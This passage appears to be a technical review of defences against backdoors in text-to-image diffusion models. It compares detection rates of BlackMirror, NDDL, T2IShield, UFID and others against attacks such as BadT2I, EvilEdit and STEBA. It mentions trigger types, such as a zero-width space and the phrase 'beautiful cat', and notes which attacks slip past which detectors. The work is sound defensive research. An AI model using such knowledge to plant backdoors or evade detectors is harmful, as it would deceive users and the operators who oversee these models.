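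How well a detector can use these differences depends on how much the similarity varies between ordinary pictures. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. The drop for VillanDiffusion is then about three standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 99%. The drop for BadT2I's cats is about half a standard deviation, which gives 65%, and the AUROC for BadT2I's patch is close to 50%.

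Four of the attacks replace a dog with a cat, yet the drop in CLIP similarity ranges from 5% to 33%, so the similarity responds to more than the swap. In BackdoorDM, textual inversion kept only 30% of the prompt's other details and BadT2I kept 82%, which fits the large drop for textual inversion and the small one for BadT2I here. CLIP similarity may mostly reflect the loss of those other details, which would make it least useful against the most precise attacks.

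UFID has a related problem, since it relies on pictures resembling one another. The similarity between pictures rose from 0.82 on clean prompts to 0.94 on triggered ones for VillanDiffusion, but only from 0.75 to between 0.76 and 0.77 for BadT2I's three targets. Two pictures of cats, one in the snow and one on a sofa, are about as different as two pictures of dogs in those places.

### How BlackMirror compares with other detectors

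Li and colleagues ran their comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each cell below gives the percentage of triggered prompts caught, then the percentage of clean prompts wrongly flagged.

| Attack and target | T2IShield | NaviT2I | UFID | CLIP | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | 31 / 27 | 80 / 4 | 76 / 52 | 56 / 44 | 90 / 14 |
| EvilEdit, object | 43 / 73 | 62 / 18 | 67 / 38 | 88 / 50 | 86 / 10 |
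| Textual inversion, object | 63 / 67 | 92 / 8 | 74 / 52 | 96 / 28 | 96 / 0 |
| Rickrolling, object | 66 / 53 | 94 / 10 | 100 / 60 | 96 / 36 | 100 / 4 |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 89 / 27 | 88 / 14 | 83 / 0 | 100 / 64 | 100 / 28 |
| BadT2I, patch | 18 / 36 | 92 / 6 | 84 / 60 | 44 / 50 | 96 / 16 |
| Rickrolling, style | 32 / 48 | 86 / 8 | 65 / 68 | 64 / 32 | 100 / 20 |
| BadT2I, style | 4 / 32 | 84 / 6 | 88 / 60 | 32 / 36 | 96 / 28 |

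T2IShield works well only against the backdoor that produces a fixed image. It misses nearly all of BadT2I's style backdoors and flags clean prompts more often than triggered ones in five of the eight settings. NaviT2I's weakest result is against EvilEdit, where it misses 38% of triggered prompts. UFID catches many triggered prompts, but against attacks other than VillanDiffusion it also flags 38% to 68% of clean ones.

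On a test where half the inputs contain a trigger, a detector that flagged every input would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. UFID's average F1 of 72% is barely better than that, and CLIP's (66%) and T2IShield's (47%) are worse.

Some of these failures come from the threshold, not the signal. Under VillanDiffusion, CLIP similarity falls sharply, yet the CLIP detector flags 64% of clean prompts. A lower threshold would probably have removed many false alarms while still catching most triggered prompts.

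BlackMirror has the highest recall in nearly every setting, but its false positive rate reaches 28%. The paper's text gives false positive rates below 5% for the BadT2I and EvilEdit object backdoors, but its results table lists 14% and 10%. The default threshold came from tests on the same attacks. For BadT2I's object backdoor, lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.9 raised the false positive rate to 36%, and raising it to 0.9999 cut recall to 50%.

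These rates are also less precise than the test description suggests. Li and colleagues mention 200 prompts per target, but almost every BlackMirror rate matches a whole-number count from a total of 50 prompts. For EvilEdit, for example, the results fit 18 of 21 triggered prompts and 3 of 29 clean ones. If a false positive rate of 16% means 4 of 25 prompts, the true rate could be between about 5% and 36%. Most of the T2IShield results fit a different mix of 35 triggered and 15 clean prompts, so the detectors may not all have been given the same test.

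Li and colleagues label a triggered prompt as clean if its picture doesn't show the target. This is reasonable if a service's operator cares only about the pictures it returns, but it can count a correct detection as a false alarm. The VillanDiffusion counts are consistent with 18 prompts labelled triggered and 32 labelled clean. If the test began with 25 of each, seven triggered prompts were relabelled as clean, and they could account for up to seven of BlackMirror's nine false alarms.

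A second round with other targets checks the threshold. BlackMirror's average F1 was 88.5%, compared with 89.5% in the first round, and its average false positive rate fell to 11%. But when BadT2I's backdoor replaced motorbikes with bikes, BlackMirror detected only 52% of the triggered prompts. Its first stage uses a language model to check whether two object names could refer to the same thing, and "bike" can mean a motorbike. CLIP detected only 16% of the triggered prompts for this target.

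BlackMirror took about 25 seconds per prompt on two graphics cards, and UFID took 24. Both spend most of that time generating the extra pictures, so users would notice the delay if either ran on every request.

### Normal diffusion dynamics and newer models

The NDDL experiments are larger, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack, drawn from DiffusionDB. They include two recent attacks, STEBA and MasqLoRA, the second of which hides a backdoor in a LoRA adapter. They also include STEDF, a detector by STEBA's developers. The table gives accuracy, the percentage of prompts classified correctly, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then on Stable Diffusion XL.

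| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | STEDF | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 71.5 / 64.8 | 84.8 / 84.3 | 96.3 / 93.2 | 99.3 / 98.2 | 99.0 / 98.7 |
| EvilEdit | 62.5 / 65.3 | 85.3 / 83.5 | 94.8 / 96.2 | 98.0 / 98.8 | 98.5 / 98.5 |
| MasqLoRA | 68.1 / 65.8 | 81.3 / 86.8 | 91.3 / 90.7 | 97.5 / 96.3 | 98.2 / 98.1 |
| Rickrolling | 62.0 / 55.8 | 85.5 / 81.3 | 88.0 / 84.1 | 96.2 / 96.5 | 98.2 / 97.3 |
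| STEBA | 52.7 / 52.8 | 73.3 / 75.8 | 79.8 / 70.8 | 89.3 / 83.3 | 96.8 / 97.2 |

NDDL and STEDF are practically tied on BadT2I and EvilEdit, where they differ by at most ten prompts out of 2,000. NDDL's clear advantage is on STEBA, the attack that every other detector handled worst, with UFID close to guessing.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α use transformers instead of a U-Net, and the results on them are weaker. Against Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL's accuracy was 91.2%, NaviT2I's 83.8% and UFID's 42.2%. NDDL's error rate was almost five times as high as for the same attack on version 1.5. On PixArt-α, the three detectors scored 92.3%, 85.5% and 52.5%. The paper has no results for T2IShield or STEDF on either model, and it tested only one attack per model, which is little evidence of how the detectors would do against other attacks.

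NDDL can also identify the trigger by replacing each token in turn with a word such as "the" or "of" and checking whether the suspicion score drops. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it found every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole-sentence trigger, compared with 96.8% and 81.5% for NaviT2I.

NDDL seems to work well only when it combines signals. Against BadT2I, its accuracy with a single signal was 63.5% for attention, 59.5% for the latent and 58.7% for the predicted noise. Accuracy rose to 89.8% with attention and the latent together, and to 99% with all three. It varied little with the choice of sampler, ranging from 97.7% to 99% across four samplers.

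The AUROC figures add less information than they should, because they are close to the accuracy figures for every detector in the main tests. For example, T2IShield's accuracy against EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 85.3% and its AUROC is 85.8%. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with that accuracy at the best threshold would have an AUROC of about 93%. The two figures would be this close if the AUROC were calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores, in which case it would mostly repeat the accuracy.

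When triggers are rare, the false positive rate matters most, and accuracy doesn't reveal it. If NDDL's errors on BadT2I were split evenly between clean and triggered prompts, its false positive rate would be 1%. With one triggered prompt in 10,000, only about one alarm in 100 would be correct, which is five times the share in the worked example.

A stricter threshold could reduce false alarms. NDDL fits a normal distribution to the scores of clean prompts and sets its cutoff a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, a cutoff at 3.7 standard deviations would flag about one clean prompt in 10,000. But each score is the highest of several window averages, and such maxima tend to produce more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the defender would have to measure the actual rate on many thousands of clean prompts.

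### The same defence in different papers

When half the prompts in a test contain a trigger, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean prompts passed. Li and colleagues' results can therefore be put on the same scale as those in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. The BadT2I and Rickrolling figures from BlackMirror are for object targets.

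| Defence and attack | Accuracy in the NDDL tests | Accuracy implied by the BlackMirror tests |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, BadT2I | 84.8% | 52.4% |
| T2IShield, EvilEdit | 85.3% | 34.8% |
| T2IShield, Rickrolling | 85.5% | 56.2% |
| NaviT2I, BadT2I | 96.3% | 88.0% |
| NaviT2I, EvilEdit | 94.8% | 72.0% |
| NaviT2I, Rickrolling | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| UFID, BadT2I | 71.5% | 62.0% |
| UFID, EvilEdit | 62.5% | 64.4% |
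| UFID, Rickrolling | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The two sets of tests roughly agree on UFID and disagree completely on T2IShield. Small samples can't explain the gap for EvilEdit, because if T2IShield passed 85% of clean prompts, it would almost never flag 11 out of 15 clean prompts.

Other evidence supports the lower figure. For BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues examined the attention maps directly and found that they become alike under VillanDiffusion's caption attack but not under EvilEdit. This fits the BlackMirror tests, where T2IShield scored high on the first attack and low on the second, and *PEPPER*'s explanation of why T2IShield fails against EvilEdit.

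T2IShield may have scored 85.3% in the NDDL tests because it detected something other than the backdoor. All the triggered EvilEdit prompts contain "beautiful cat", and most clean prompts from DiffusionDB presumably don't. Inserting a phrase into a prompt changes the attention maps even in a clean model, so a detector could learn to separate the two groups even if the model had no backdoor. The two studies also used different styles of prompt. Li and colleagues had a language model write short captions like those in the Flickr dataset, while the DiffusionDB prompts were written by people trying to generate particular images.

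Running the same triggered prompts through a clean model would test this explanation. If a detector flagged them at nearly the same rate, it would be responding to the wording. NDDL's evidence for abnormal dynamics comes from comparing ordinary prompts with versions that contain the trigger, all on backdoored models, so the same control would help there too.

### BackdoorDM's results for T2IShield and textual perturbation

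Besides flagging prompts, T2IShield can try to disable the trigger it finds. Lin and colleagues tested this on BackdoorDM's five object-replacement attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to zero for all five, from as high as 96.8% for Rickrolling, but accuracy on clean prompts also fell to zero, from between 71% and 84%. T2IShield is useless by these measures, because a program that returned a blank picture for every prompt would get the same scores.

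The February 2025 version of the benchmark doesn't explain this result. A clean accuracy of exactly zero is odd even for a badly damaged model, because GPT-4o gives credit for each correct detail. BiBadDiff's model, for example, still scored 19%. Perhaps T2IShield blocked every clean prompt and the evaluation script counted blocked prompts as failures. However, T2IShield flagged only 45% of clean prompts on average in the BlackMirror tests, so it would have had to behave very differently here. Alternatively, the pictures may have been blank, or the script may have failed to read them. Looking at a few of the pictures would probably settle the question.

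Lin and colleagues also tested textual perturbation, but only its synonym version. It lowered the ASR for some attacks but raised BadT2I's from 40% to about 83%. With 1,000 pictures, a rise that large can't be due to chance.

Replacing words with synonyms leaves BadT2I's trigger intact because the trigger is a zero-width space. That explains why the defence failed, but not why it made the attack more successful. Perhaps the synonym tool sometimes replaced "dog" with the name of another animal. If that animal was the target, the picture would count as a success even without the backdoor. Or the new words may have described the dog less clearly, making it easier for the backdoor to replace the dog with the target. Testing the reworded prompts on a clean model would distinguish these explanations, since a clean model would produce the target only if the first were right.

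For this trigger, a filter that deletes invisible characters would be simpler and wouldn't change the meaning of any prompt. It would do nothing against EvilEdit, whose trigger consists of ordinary words. Rewording can break such a trigger, but it can also create one by accident, for example by changing "pretty dog" to "beautiful dog". SemBD is even harder to defend against by rewording because paraphrases also activate it.

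PEPPER changes the prompt more thoroughly, and in its own tests VillanDiffusion was almost the only attack that still worked. T2IShield and UFID detect that attack best in the BlackMirror tests, so a defender could combine PEPPER with one of them. The detector would have to check the prompt before PEPPER rewrites it.
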